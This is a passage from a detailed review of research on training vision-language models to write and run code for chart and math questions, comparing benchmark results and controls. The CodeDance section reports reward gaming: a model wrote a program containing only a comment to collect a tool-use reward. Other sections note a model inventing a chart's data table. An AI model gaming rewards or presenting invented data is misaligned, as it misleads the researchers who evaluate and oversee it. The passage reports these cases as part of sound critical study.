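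MSE = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (original − copy)²

Gemini then lists the differences between the two images and revises the program. If it misread a point at 75 as 72, the copy shows the point too low. After two rounds of revision, it answers the question from the original image and the final program.

On CharXiv, a test with 1,000 questions about charts in scientific papers, Gemini scored 58% when it answered directly. RECODE scored 73% before any revision, 76% after one round and 77% after two. People score about 80%. On ChartQA, the gain was smaller, from 89.4% to 93.2%.

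A breakdown on 200 chart questions suggests that careful copying helped more than comparing the images:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75% |
| One program, simple prompt | 78% |
| One program, with stepwise instructions, extracted text and no random data | 89% |
| Best of five programs by pixel error | 92% |
| The same, after two rounds of revision | 95% |

The ban on random data was necessary because Gemini sometimes imitated a chart's general look by drawing random points from a bell curve. The resulting chart contained none of the original values and changed every time the program ran.

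Shen and colleagues made the charts for these 200 questions by running code that a model had written. A program could therefore reproduce the charts closely, which makes the questions easier than real ones in that respect. The main comparison is also uneven, since RECODE uses about 16 model calls per question and the direct answer uses one. Some of the gain might come from the extra attempts.

Pixel error is a crude test of whether the numbers are right. Suppose a sales chart measures 800 by 600 pixels, its bars are 100 pixels wide, and 500 units are 400 pixels tall. Reading 431 as 481 makes a bar 40 pixels too tall, which changes less than 1% of the image. A different font or margin could easily change more of the image.

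The numbers in the final program are still estimates. One published example asks about values halfway between plotted points. Gemini wrote out the averages in words instead of running a calculation, and for one curve it used 0.55 and 0.75, although the published program contains 0.45 and 0.65. The answer was correct with either pair, but a slip like this could produce a wrong answer even when the model has read the values well.

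### Drawing on the figure instead of copying it

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs*, also let a model draw. Their system, SVGLM, adds helpful lines to a geometry figure, such as a radius or a perpendicular, by writing SVG, a text format that describes lines and shapes by their coordinates. The model then looks at the result. SVGLM doesn't redraw the original or compare two images, so it has no direct way to detect a misread label.

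After training on 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 19.5% to 30.9% on problems that benefit from extra lines. Ordinary training on worked solutions raised it to only 21.8%. In a separate test of the components, Chen and colleagues found that seeing its drawing helped the model, which scored 26.8% with the drawing and 23.8% when it only wrote the SVG code.

However, the possible benefit is limited. The untrained model scored only 34.0% when given the correct finished drawing. A small model can fail to choose the right theorem even with the right line already drawn.

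### Whether general models have overtaken these systems

In school geometry, they have. These are the published scores on Geometry3K, with guessing allowed for Inter-GPS and Pi-GPS:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Inter-GPS | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 58.6% |
| Pi-GPS | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering directly | 90.8% |
| Human experts | 90.9% |
| RECODE, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% |

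Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025, beat the specialised solvers without any formal language, leading Pi-GPS by 13 points. The problems have been public since 2021, so some may have been in its training data, but that is unlikely to explain so large a lead. RECODE gained a further 3.4 points, or about 20 of the 601 test problems.

The same may be happening with harder geometry. Without any special training, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.8% on the SVGLM test, about what the older model scored after it was trained to draw. Chen and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training data included the test data, partly because further training lowered its score to 22.8%.

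Circuits are different because simulators still improved general models' results a lot in the most recent tests. The clearest example is the 18-point gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro on textbook problems, although a model from late 2026 would probably leave less room for improvement. But in their circuit study, Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 19.06% when it had to derive a formula instead of a number. An ordinary SPICE simulation returns numbers, so the system would also need a symbolic solver for those questions.

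## Training experiments that teach a model to write and run code

Training can make a model better at writing programs because it changes the model's parameters. Prompting can get a model to write a program, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to write one. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers give the model example solutions and adjust it to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

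Most of the experiments below start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from early 2025. The strongest current models would probably gain less.

### VisTIRA: learning from GPT-4o's solutions

Khaki and colleagues built VisTIRA from SnapAsk, a private collection of about 303,000 homework images in mathematics and physics. For each image, they prompted GPT-4o to explain its approach in words and write a Python function to solve the problem, using exact fractions and square roots instead of decimals. A harness ran the function, and GPT-4o used the output to finish its solution.

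SnapAsk has no answer key. To filter out mistakes, Khaki and colleagues also had GPT-4o solve each problem in words alone, and kept a solution only if the two answers matched exactly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 147,948 solutions, about 49% of the total.

They tested the model on 5,000 SnapAsk photographs and 5,000 typeset images. The typeset problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection that runs from standard exercises to olympiad questions. A language model converted each problem into LaTeX, a typesetting language, and software turned that into an image. Here are the results:

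| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Homework photographs | Typeset images |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.53% | 58.77% |
| Trained on solutions in words | 34.18% | 58.10% |
| Trained on solutions with code | 37.96% | 60.97% |

The middle row is a control model trained on the same images but without code. It gained 1.65 points on the photographs. Training on 148,000 homework solutions of any kind teaches a model what such photographs look like and what form the answers should take, so 3.78 points is a better estimate of what the code added than the full 5.43-point gain.

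On typeset images, training on words made almost no difference, but the model trained with code beat the control by 2.87 points. With 5,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so both advantages over the control are probably real.

The control doesn't show how the code helped, because no version wrote programs without running them. Khaki and colleagues' examples suggest that exact arithmetic was only part of the benefit. In one problem, the untrained model made a calculation error, reducing 200 modulo 101 to −1 instead of −2. The trained model used SymPy to find the right answer.

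Another problem was to count the multiples of 1001² that have the form 10ʲ − 10ⁱ, with i and j even and no greater than 99. The untrained model set up the problem with the wrong condition for divisibility and answered 47. The trained model avoided this set-up error by replacing a difficult argument with a search. It wrote a loop that checked all 1,176 pairs and correctly found no multiples.

In a third problem, a man digs for 400 hours at 4 feet per hour. The untrained model treated the hole as 400 feet deep. The trained model worked out 1,600 feet in words before it wrote any code, so Python only repeated a calculation that was already right.

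### Where the reference answers came from

Khaki and colleagues don't say how they obtained reference answers for the photographs. SnapAsk has none, so they almost certainly used the answers on which GPT-4o's two solutions agreed. If so, 37.96% measures agreement with GPT-4o, and a model gets no credit for correctly reading an exponent that GPT-4o misread twice. The test would also leave out every problem on which GPT-4o's two answers differed, and those problems were probably harder than average.

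This weakens the comparison with the untrained model, because imitating GPT-4o would raise the score even where GPT-4o was wrong. The comparison with the control is fairer, since the control presumably learned from GPT-4o's answers too. NuminaMath has its own answers, so the smaller gain on typeset images is more trustworthy.

The filter also limited what the model could learn. If GPT-4o miscalculated in words but Python got the right result, the answers differed and the filter removed the solution from the training set, even though code is most useful in those cases. The remaining examples could teach the model to write working code, but only on problems that GPT-4o could also solve without it. With a real answer key, Khaki and colleagues could have kept the cases where only the code was right.

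Each solution contains exactly one block of code, although the method allows several. The model therefore saw no examples of a second program fixing one that failed. Two matching answers could also contain the same reading error.

### Better reading helped more than code

Khaki and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on several forms of the NuminaMath problems. Some forms included text that DeepSeek-OCR, a text-recognition model, had extracted from the image.

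| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 64.19% | 79.94% |
| Typeset image | 58.77% | 73.94% |
| Typeset image and extracted text | 63.89% | 76.37% |
| Extracted text only | 58.80% | 77.49% |
| Typeset image with added noise | 59.26% | 72.65% |

Adding the extracted text raised the small model's score by 5.12 points, more than twice the 2.20 points gained from training with code. In a sample of 300 problems, those the model solved only with the extracted text were longer, averaging 87 tokens of that text compared with 61 for those it solved either way. Khaki and colleagues call text recognition and code complementary. This is plausible, but they report no test of the two together.

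Some of their other conclusions don't match their results. They write that the gap between text and images is larger for small models, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 5.42 points and GPT-5 lost 6.00. The small model lost slightly more as a share of its text score (8.4% versus 7.5%). But two even smaller models from the next generation, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B, lost only 2.20 and 1.07 points on a random sample of 814 of the problems, so a model's generation seems to matter more than its size.

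Adding extracted text to the image raised GPT-5's accuracy by 2.43 points, although they write that it lowered it. GPT-5 did better still with the extracted text alone.

Qwen3-VL-4B scored 89.59% on its images without any training in code, while GPT-5 scored 73.94% on the full set. That is surprising for such a small model, and the newer models may have trained on some of the NuminaMath problems, which are public. But if even a small part of the difference is real, using a newer model helps far more than VisTIRA's training did.

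The noise included blur, compression, paper tint and slight rotation. GPT-5 lost 1.29 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 0.49, which could be chance. Khaki and colleagues think Qwen's reading was already too poor for the noise to cause further errors. A simpler explanation is that the text was still easy to read, as they intended when they chose a medium level of noise.

### Rewarding attempts instead of supplying solutions

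Fine-tuning on examples can teach a model to copy unnecessary code, while reinforcement learning can reward code for leading to a right answer. Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt receives a reward r. Its advantage is

advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

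Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

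This reward favors code only when code makes right answers more frequent. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that plain reinforcement learning raised accuracy while the share of attempts using a tool fell to nearly zero. That drop may be fine if the model no longer needs the tool, but it is a problem if the model stops using the tool before learning to use it well. Many researchers therefore add a reward for using tools.

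### CodeDance: a reward that depends on difficulty

*CodeDance* is one of several models, along with Thyme and DeepEyesV2, that learned to write code in two stages. Its developers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 34,000 examples of calculations, crops and drawings, then used reinforcement learning. The reward adds up scores for a right answer, the correct format and tool use. The main part of the tool reward is

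tool reward = w × d × (calls that ran successfully ÷ all calls)

Here w is 1 if the final answer is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. The factor d depends on m, the share of the group's attempts that are right:

d = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4 × (0.5 − m))) − 0.2

The value of d is 0.68 when no attempt is right, 0.30 when half are, and −0.08 when all are. Working code therefore receives a bonus on hard questions and a small penalty once more than about 85% of attempts succeed. Each program that fails to run receives a separate penalty of 0.5.

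CodeDance compares its reward with a simpler one from an earlier model, DeepEyes, that gives a bonus for successful tool calls whenever the answer is right. Across seven tests, rewarding only the answer and format gave an average accuracy of 66.8% in 1.42 turns per question. Adding the DeepEyes bonus raised the average to 2.26 turns and lowered accuracy to 65.6%. CodeDance's reward gave the highest accuracy, 68.1%.

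The simpler bonus also encouraged fake tool use. In one attempt, the model wrote a program containing only a comment that no code was needed. The program ran without an error, so the attempt received full marks for tool use.

On tests that require numbers, accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Before training | After examples | After rewards for answer and format | With the tool reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
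| MathVision | 25.0% | 23.0% | 28.6% | 29.6% |
| MathVerse | 45.1% | 41.4% | 46.5% | 46.8% |
| CountBench | 76.5% | 85.3% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| PixmoCount | 50.4% | 66.9% | 72.9% | 77.1% |

The first two tests contain mathematics problems with figures, and the others require counting objects. On the mathematics tests, learning from examples lowered accuracy, and ordinary reinforcement learning then raised it above its starting level. The tool reward added only 1.0 and 0.3 points. On two more mathematics tests, MathVista and WeMath, the fully trained model scored 2.2 and 4.2 points higher than the untrained one, and on ChartQA it scored 1.2 points higher.

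The gains in counting are much larger, but the training data included PixmoCount's training set. CodeDance also lacks a control like VisTIRA's, a model trained on the same problems without code. Training on counting problems could therefore explain much of the improvement.

*Visual-RFT++* (2026) gives full credit for any output inside an executable code block, without checking the code. In early experiments, rewarding only correct code made the model settle on a few fixed solutions that did not transfer well to other problems. The looser reward avoids this, but a program containing only a comment would presumably also earn full credit.

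### Learning which charts to turn into code

Code does harm when the model can't extract the data the program needs. In *Visual Programmability*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025; not the FinMMR group) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose between writing code and reasoning in words for each chart question. The model first writes a marker for its choice. If it chooses code, it copies the chart's data into a Python table and works from that.

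In the published examples, the model generates the program's result itself, so the experiment does not involve code execution. It still shows whether writing out the data helps and whether a model can learn when to do so.

For training, human annotators judged whether code could preserve the information that each question needed. The reward then had four parts:

reward = 0.8 × answer + 0.3 × choice + 0.15 × data + 0.05 × format

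The choice score is highest when the model uses the method the annotators preferred and answers correctly, lower when it uses that method but answers incorrectly, and zero when it uses the other method. The data score applies only when the model chooses code. It compares the model's table with the true one, mostly by the share of values that match to within 1%.

Tang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train one model to answer only in words and another to answer only with code:

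| Test | Words only | Code only | Learned choice | How often it chose code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartX | 61.5% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 76.0% |
| ChartBench | 52.8% | 54.0% | 54.8% | 66.6% |
| ChartQA | 86.6% | 86.7% | 86.4% | 98.3% |
| CharXiv | 43.8% | 41.9% | 44.3% | 10.1% |
| Average | 61.2% | 61.7% | 62.8% | – |

Letting the model choose between code and words raised its average score by 1.6 points over a model trained to use only words. Most of the improvement over the untrained model, which scored 58.2% in words, came from reinforcement learning itself. On ChartQA, the model wrote code for almost every question but did no better than in words.

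The harm from using code on the wrong chart is clearest in CharXiv's complicated scientific figures. Before any training, requiring code lowered accuracy there from 38.4% to 28.8%. A model fine-tuned to write code for the simple charts in ChartX did even worse on CharXiv, scoring 18.4%, though it reached 71.6% on ChartX. A similar model trained to answer in words scored 37.2% on CharXiv and 69.8% on ChartX. In one CharXiv example, the code-only model invented a table of data and used it to reach an answer of 8, when the correct answer was 26.

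On suitable charts, writing out the data as a table can help a model read the values more accurately. In one example, the models had to work out how much sea freight had grown over a year. The words-only model estimated 100,000 kg for January and 250,000 kg for December, and answered 150,000. The model with a choice wrote out every month, including 150,000 for January and 370,000 for December, and correctly answered 220,000. Both models subtracted correctly, so exact arithmetic would not have helped the words-only model.

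Answers on ChartX were right 85.6% of the time when the table's data score was above 0.8, and 48.4% of the time when it was below 0.6. Better tables may not be the only cause of this difference, because clear charts probably make both the table and the answer easier to get right.

Tang and colleagues then removed parts of the reward. With only the answer and format scores, the model never chose code, and with the data score added, it always did. It used both methods only when the reward also included the score for choosing well. Whether the learned choice beat code alone depended on model size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, code alone averaged 56.5% and beat the learned choice by almost 5 points, but at 32 billion parameters the learned choice was slightly better, at 61.0% to 60.4%.

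### AutoTool: a control without tools, and the cost of extra calls

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, trained a model called AutoTool to decide whether it needs a tool. Its only tool enlarges part of the image, which can't directly improve arithmetic. However, the experiment includes a useful control and measures how much time needless tool calls take.

AutoTool also begins by writing a marker for its choice. A right answer earns a bonus in either mode, as long as the model does what the marker indicates. A wrong answer after using the tool receives a penalty of half that size. To stop the model from settling on one mode too early, the bonus changes with F, the share of attempts in tool mode:

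bonus with the tool = 1.2 + 0.5 − F
bonus without it = 1.2 − 0.5 + F

If 80% of attempts are in tool mode, the bonus is 0.9 for tool mode and 1.5 for answering in words, which encourages the model to answer in words. Ma and colleagues remove this adjustment for the last 20 of 80 training steps.

On V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69.1% before additional training, and AutoTool scored 90.1%. A control trained with text-only reinforcement learning scored 85.3%, so more than three quarters of the 21-point gain was achieved without any tool. DeepEyes, which enlarged part of the image for every question, scored 87.4%.

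AutoTool's gains on quantitative problems were small: 2.2 points on MathVista, 2.3 on MathVerse, 3.2 on WeMath and 0.2 on the full MathVision test. Ma and colleagues report no words-only control for these tests, so ordinary reinforcement learning could explain all the improvement.

Their scores for the untrained model also show why gains shouldn't be compared across papers. They report 14.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision, while CodeDance reports 25.0%. That difference is larger than the gain from training in either paper, and presumably comes from how each group ran or scored the test.

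Unnecessary tool calls take a lot of time. Training took 44.9 hours for DeepEyes and 35.8 for AutoTool, and AutoTool answered the test questions in 25% to 45% less time. Extra calls can also lower accuracy. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, DeepEyes scored 86.0%, the untrained model 87.2% and AutoTool 88.9%. In one example, DeepEyes was asked where a person was relative to a car, but it enlarged only the car, leaving the person out of view. Wang, Feng and colleagues likewise report in *AdaTooler-V* that models often use vision tools unnecessarily, which adds overhead and reduces performance.

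### AIR: training on calculations

CodeDance and AutoTool mostly learned to work on images. *AIR* (Han, Lan and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to run Python when a problem requires a difficult calculation.

Han and colleagues started with written solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept only those that matched an answer key, which Khaki and colleagues did not have. Gemini then replaced the calculations with Python, and Han and colleagues ran each program to check its output. An answer key is much better evidence than two matching answers from one model. But every example started from a written solution with the right answer, so these examples also leave out problems that Gemini could solve only with code.

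The next stage addressed this. For each candidate problem, the model made several attempts in words and several with code. Han and colleagues kept the problem if

success rate with code − success rate in words > δ

where δ is a threshold they can adjust. For example, with a threshold of 0.2, a problem that the model solves in three of eight attempts in words and six of eight with code would qualify, because the difference is 0.375. They selected a second set of problems by asking a stronger model which ones needed code.

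During reinforcement learning, the reward also depends on the proportion of a group's attempts that use code. This is meant to let the model decide when code is worthwhile. Without this control, training became less stable as tool use increased, and in some runs the model collapsed completely.

Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy by 6.1 points, and by 9.9 points on responses that used code. More than 95% of tool calls succeeded. These accuracy gains are the largest here from training aimed at calculation, but they were measured against the model before reinforcement learning, not against a model that received the same training but reasoned in words. The 9.9-point gain is also hard to interpret because training changes which problems the model solves with code.

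### Rewards for leaving the tool alone

Several later systems set the reward for using a tool by checking whether the model can solve the problem without it. *Beacon* (2026) compares attempts at the same problem. A correct answer reached with code earns the full reward if no text-only attempt is correct, and a reduced reward otherwise. This is simpler than CodeDance's formula, which uses overall accuracy across the attempts and doesn't distinguish between success with code and success without it.

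*ToolVision* (2026) measures each problem's need for tools in advance by counting how often the model succeeds with and without them. Successful tool use receives a bonus of 0.5 on problems with a strong need, 0.2 on those with a weak need and nothing on the rest. Each tool call after the sixth carries a penalty of 0.05.

Such rewards can greatly change how often a model uses its tools. A model in *Beyond the Eye* (2026) used its visual tools on almost every problem early in training. By the end, it used them on about 0.2% of easy problems and 41% of hard ones.

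*From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against rewarding tool calls at all, because any such reward gives the model a goal besides the right answer. It rewards only correct answers and concentrates on questions where the tool's output affects the result, which is similar to how Han and colleagues selected their problems. The paper reports consistent improvements over other tool-using models on 13 tests.

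Choosing when to write code is useful only if the code is good. *Learning Where Outcomes Change* (2026) gave six models geometry problems with correct code describing the diagram. All six did best with both the diagram and the code, and the code helped most where the model was weak at reading the diagram. When the open models had only code they had written and no diagram, they scored 11.7 to 16.6 points lower than with the supplied code.

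One way to avoid this problem is to write a good program once and reuse it. *VisualCoding* (2026) develops a program for each family of visual problems, corrects it using training examples with known answers, and runs it directly on new problems. Across four tests, this method outscored an ordinary tool-using agent by 9.33 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 25.14 points with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Running the saved program directly also worked better than showing it to the model or letting the model call it as a tool, probably because the model had fewer chances to make a mistake.

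## Tests of whether the tool was responsible for the right answer

A model usually scores higher after it learns to run code, but the code may not be the reason. VisTIRA's control model, which was trained only on solutions written in words, also improved slightly on homework photographs. Nor does a single correct answer after a program run prove that the program helped, because the model might have reached the same answer without running anything.

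One test is to ask the same questions again without the tool. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, did this with Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two vision-language models that write code as they reason. In one example, a model was asked to name the material of a glove in a street-food photograph. It wrote and ran a program before answering, but the program only displayed the original image again, without enlarging or sharpening it. A model with no tools answered correctly on its first try.

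### What the developers credited to code

Both systems started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and went through the same two training stages as CodeDance. For the first stage of *Thyme*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected about 500,000 examples. Most involved answering directly or editing images, and only 15,000 involved calculation. When they trained on all the examples together, Thyme hardly learned to write code for calculations, so they saved the calculation examples for a separate round at the end of the stage.

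In one published calculation, Thyme made sensible use of code to find the constants in a formula for the cooking time of a goose, t = a × mᵇ, where m is the goose's mass. A table gives 2.75 hours for 3 kg and 3.75 hours for 6 kg. Thyme divided one equation by the other to get 2ᵇ = 3.75 ÷ 2.75, then used Python to calculate b ≈ 0.447 and, in a second call, a ≈ 1.68.

In another case, Thyme had to find side a of a right triangle with a 60° angle and a hypotenuse of 9. It confused a with the other short side, b, and had Python multiply 0.5 by 9. The result, 4.5, is the length of b, while a is about 7.8, so this was a reading error.

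Zhang and colleagues attribute Thyme's better mathematics scores partly to turning complex calculations into code. *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also credits tools for its model's gains, including 7.1 points on MathVerse, a test of problems with diagrams. The model can also search the web.

An experiment in the DeepEyesV2 paper suggests another explanation. In a setting that required tool use, the untrained model scored 36.2% on MathVerse. Training on examples of reasoning with code raised the score only to 36.7%, but adding long solutions written entirely in words raised it to about 47%. Hong and colleagues conclude that better reasoning leads to better tool use. The written solutions may also have raised the score directly, without improving tool use.

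### The same models with tools forbidden

Guo and colleagues compared each released model with two tool-free alternatives. The first was the same model, instructed to reason in text and not use code. The second was a new model that reasoned only in text, also based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained it first on 53,000 of DeepEyesV2's training examples, which a larger model had rewritten without the tool calls, and then with reinforcement learning on 30,000 questions from the same source.

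Here are the scores on six tests of mathematics and logic with pictures:

| Test | DeepEyesV2, tools | DeepEyesV2, forbidden | Thyme, tools | Thyme, forbidden | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 72.5 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 74.6 |
| MathVerse | 52.2 | 48.6 | 47.3 | 41.6 | 51.6 |
| MathVision | 28.4 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 24.9 | 29.3 |
| WeMath | 37.8 | 43.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| DynaMath | 57.6 | 57.9 | 54.1 | 54.3 | 56.8 |
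| LogicVista | 48.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 49.2 |

Scores moved by up to 1.3 points when Guo and colleagues repeated a test, so most of the differences between scores with and without tools are too small to mean much. Tools raised DeepEyesV2's score by 3.6 points on MathVerse and lowered it by 5.3 on WeMath. The text-only model had the highest average, 51.3, compared with 49.4 for DeepEyesV2 with tools and 45.6 for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

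Code can explain almost none of Thyme's 5.7-point advantage on MathVerse, although this looks like the strongest result for tools. Thyme called a tool on only 48 of the 3,940 questions. Compared with the tool-free run, 11 of those 48 answers changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, a gain of 0.3 points. The rest must come from the different prompt or from chance.

The same counts cast doubt on the conclusions of Zhang and colleagues, who developed Thyme. They reported gains over Qwen2.5-VL-7B of 5.0 points on WeMath and 9.2 on LogicVista. In Guo and colleagues' runs, Thyme called a tool on two WeMath questions and no LogicVista questions. Training improved the model, but it answered nearly all of these questions without running code. Zhang and colleagues also saw code use fall quickly during reinforcement learning, as the model learned to answer in words, which was more efficient.

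By contrast, DeepEyesV2 called a tool on nearly every question, even though Hong and colleagues report that reinforcement learning taught it to call tools selectively. The two groups may have used different prompts or settings.

### Problems solved only with tools

Even when scores are similar, tools could still be useful if they let a model solve different problems. To check, Guo and colleagues examined all the problems each model solved with tools across 15 tests, which also covered photographs, printed text and charts. Of these problems, 93.2% of DeepEyesV2's and 96.0% of Thyme's were also solved by at least one of the two tool-free alternatives.

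These percentages slightly favor the tool-free side, which gets two chances at each problem. The overlap is still large when the comparison uses only the same model with tools forbidden, at about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme, calculated from the published breakdown.

The share of problems solved only when tools were available was largest on hard tests. On MathVision, a set of competition problems, it was 25.7% for DeepEyesV2 and 19.8% for Thyme. But Thyme's share is about 150 problems, and Thyme called a tool on only eight MathVision questions. It therefore solved nearly all of those 150 without calling a tool in the run where tools were available, and missed them in the other runs. Models often get hard questions right or wrong by chance, so some of DeepEyesV2's 25.7% is probably chance too.

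The overlap shows that the tool was rarely necessary, but the tool may still have produced the answer, just as a calculator can for someone who knows long division. A tool might also make a model more reliable on problems that it solves only some of the time. Measuring that would require many attempts per problem with and without tools, while the overlap compares one answer from each.

### Corrected and spoiled answers

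Guo and colleagues then looked only at questions on which a model had called a tool, and compared each answer with the tool-free one. Both answers can be right (a preserved success) or both wrong (an unrepaired failure). If only the answer with the tool is right, the call counts as a correction, and if only the tool-free answer is right, the call counts as an induced error. Here are the results for mathematics and logic, with the same model under the tool-free prompt as the comparison:

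| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 (15,175 questions) | Thyme (123 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved success | 39.8% | 31.7% |
| Unrepaired failure | 37.1% | 43.1% |
| Correction | 11.4% | 22.0% |
| Induced error | 11.6% | 3.3% |

DeepEyesV2 gained about 1,730 right answers with its tools and lost about 1,760, so the calls had no net benefit. These numbers don't show that any particular call corrected or spoiled an answer, because two runs of a model that sometimes guesses would also differ in both directions by similar amounts.

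Thyme's calls look better, with 27 corrections and only four induced errors. That imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance, and Thyme may have learned to use code mainly on problems where it helps. Compared with the text-only model, the imbalance was smaller, with 28 corrections and 11 errors. Either way, the benefit is limited to the fewer than 1% of these questions on which Thyme used code.

A tool would be most valuable for the unrepaired failures, which made up more than a third of both models' calls. Guo and colleagues don't divide these failures into reading, set-up and calculation errors. The triangle example from Thyme shows how such a failure can happen even when the code runs without errors.

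Guo and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, judge whether the output of each tool call was new, correct and properly used. People checked 40% of the judgements and broadly agreed with them. On mathematics and logic, 47.7% of DeepEyesV2's calls only confirmed what the model had already worked out, while 40.4% supplied new and correct information that the model used.

Across all task types, DeepEyesV2 still answered 59.7% of the questions in the second group correctly when it was forbidden to use tools. Tool calls most likely made a difference on the remaining 40.3%, though some of those differences will also be due to chance.

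DeepEyesV2 generally wrote less on mathematics tests when it used tools. On MathVision, it averaged 904 tokens per question with tools and 1,626 without, and it also wrote less with tools on four of the other five tests. Guo and colleagues report no consistent reduction overall, because the model wrote more with tools on photographs, printed text and most charts. The text-only model used even fewer tokens on MathVision, averaging 541.

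### Keeping only the call or only its result

A tool call could help because its output contains something new, or because writing the code makes the model organise the problem. To separate these effects, Guo and colleagues edited responses the models had already generated and had the models answer again. They kept the code but left the output blank in one version, and kept only the output in the other.

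DeepEyesV2's scores changed like this:

| Test | Code and output | Code only | Output only | Tools forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 52.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 48.6 |
| WeMath | 37.8 | 36.2 | 29.9 | 43.1 |
| ChartQA | 88.1 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.3 |

DeepEyesV2 scored almost 5 points higher on ChartQA with tools, but most of that gain remained when the tool output was blank. Writing the code seems to have helped more than running it. A program for a chart question has to list the values and pair them with their labels. The earlier experiment on learning when to turn charts into code also found that writing out the data could improve chart reading without execution.

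On MathVerse, by contrast, blanking the code's output lowered the score by 4.2 points, to about the same level as when tools were forbidden. This is the study's best evidence that running code, and not just writing it, can produce right answers.

DeepEyesV2's low scores with only the output don't show that outputs are useless. Its training included no responses in which a number appears without the calculation that produced it, so it may have been unable to interpret the number.

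Guo and colleagues conclude that, for Thyme, the output matters more than the code. On mathematics and logic, the output-only version matched the full version in being right or wrong on 89.6% of questions, compared with 88.8% for the code-only version. But Thyme called tools on fewer than 1% of these questions, so the edits can't explain why each version disagreed with the full one on more than 10%. Most of that disagreement must be ordinary variation between runs, so the 0.8-point gap is uninformative.

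### How far these results apply

Guo and colleagues studied two 7-billion-parameter models, both based on a model from early 2025. Larger and newer models write better code and show clear gains from tools on some tests.

The two models were also trained on nothing like the prompt that forbids code. This should lower their scores without tools, so the similar averages are more convincing. It also makes individual gaps harder to interpret, as Thyme's result on MathVerse shows.

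The text-only model is only an approximate control. Its examples came from a weaker teacher than DeepEyesV2's, and it trained on fewer questions. However, for reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues selected questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which are the most useful for learning. Its higher average therefore does not prove that training without tools is better.

Most of the test questions depend on understanding a diagram and choosing a method, and the arithmetic is usually short, so a calculator can't help much. Guo and colleagues didn't sort the questions by how much calculation they require, so their averages could hide a benefit on the questions that require the most.

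### Code output in place of an argument

A tool can also change how a model reasons even when the final answer is right. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes one such change, tool-induced myopia, in which the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. For example, the model may use a program to test many cases and then present the pattern as established. Using code for a calculation within a complete argument doesn't count as tool-induced myopia.

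One of their problems asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that searched up to some limit and found three sets, whose smallest numbers are 1, 2 and 6. The model answered that these were probably the only ones. This is correct, but the search couldn't rule out solutions above its limit.

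The missing step is short. If the smallest number is n, the third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), and the other two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The difference between that smallest sum and that largest product is

n² − 3n − 18 = (n − 6)(n + 3)

This is positive whenever n is greater than 6, so no larger set can work. A program that checks n from 1 to 6 then completes the proof.

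To study this behaviour, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems given as text. They used GPT-5 to select problems for which Python would be useful but not sufficient. They then tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without a code interpreter.

One study measured accuracy, then evaluated the reasoning behind correct answers in three ways. GPT-5 compared two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. A separate model, trained to grade mathematical reasoning, scored each step.

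| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Solution with code preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |

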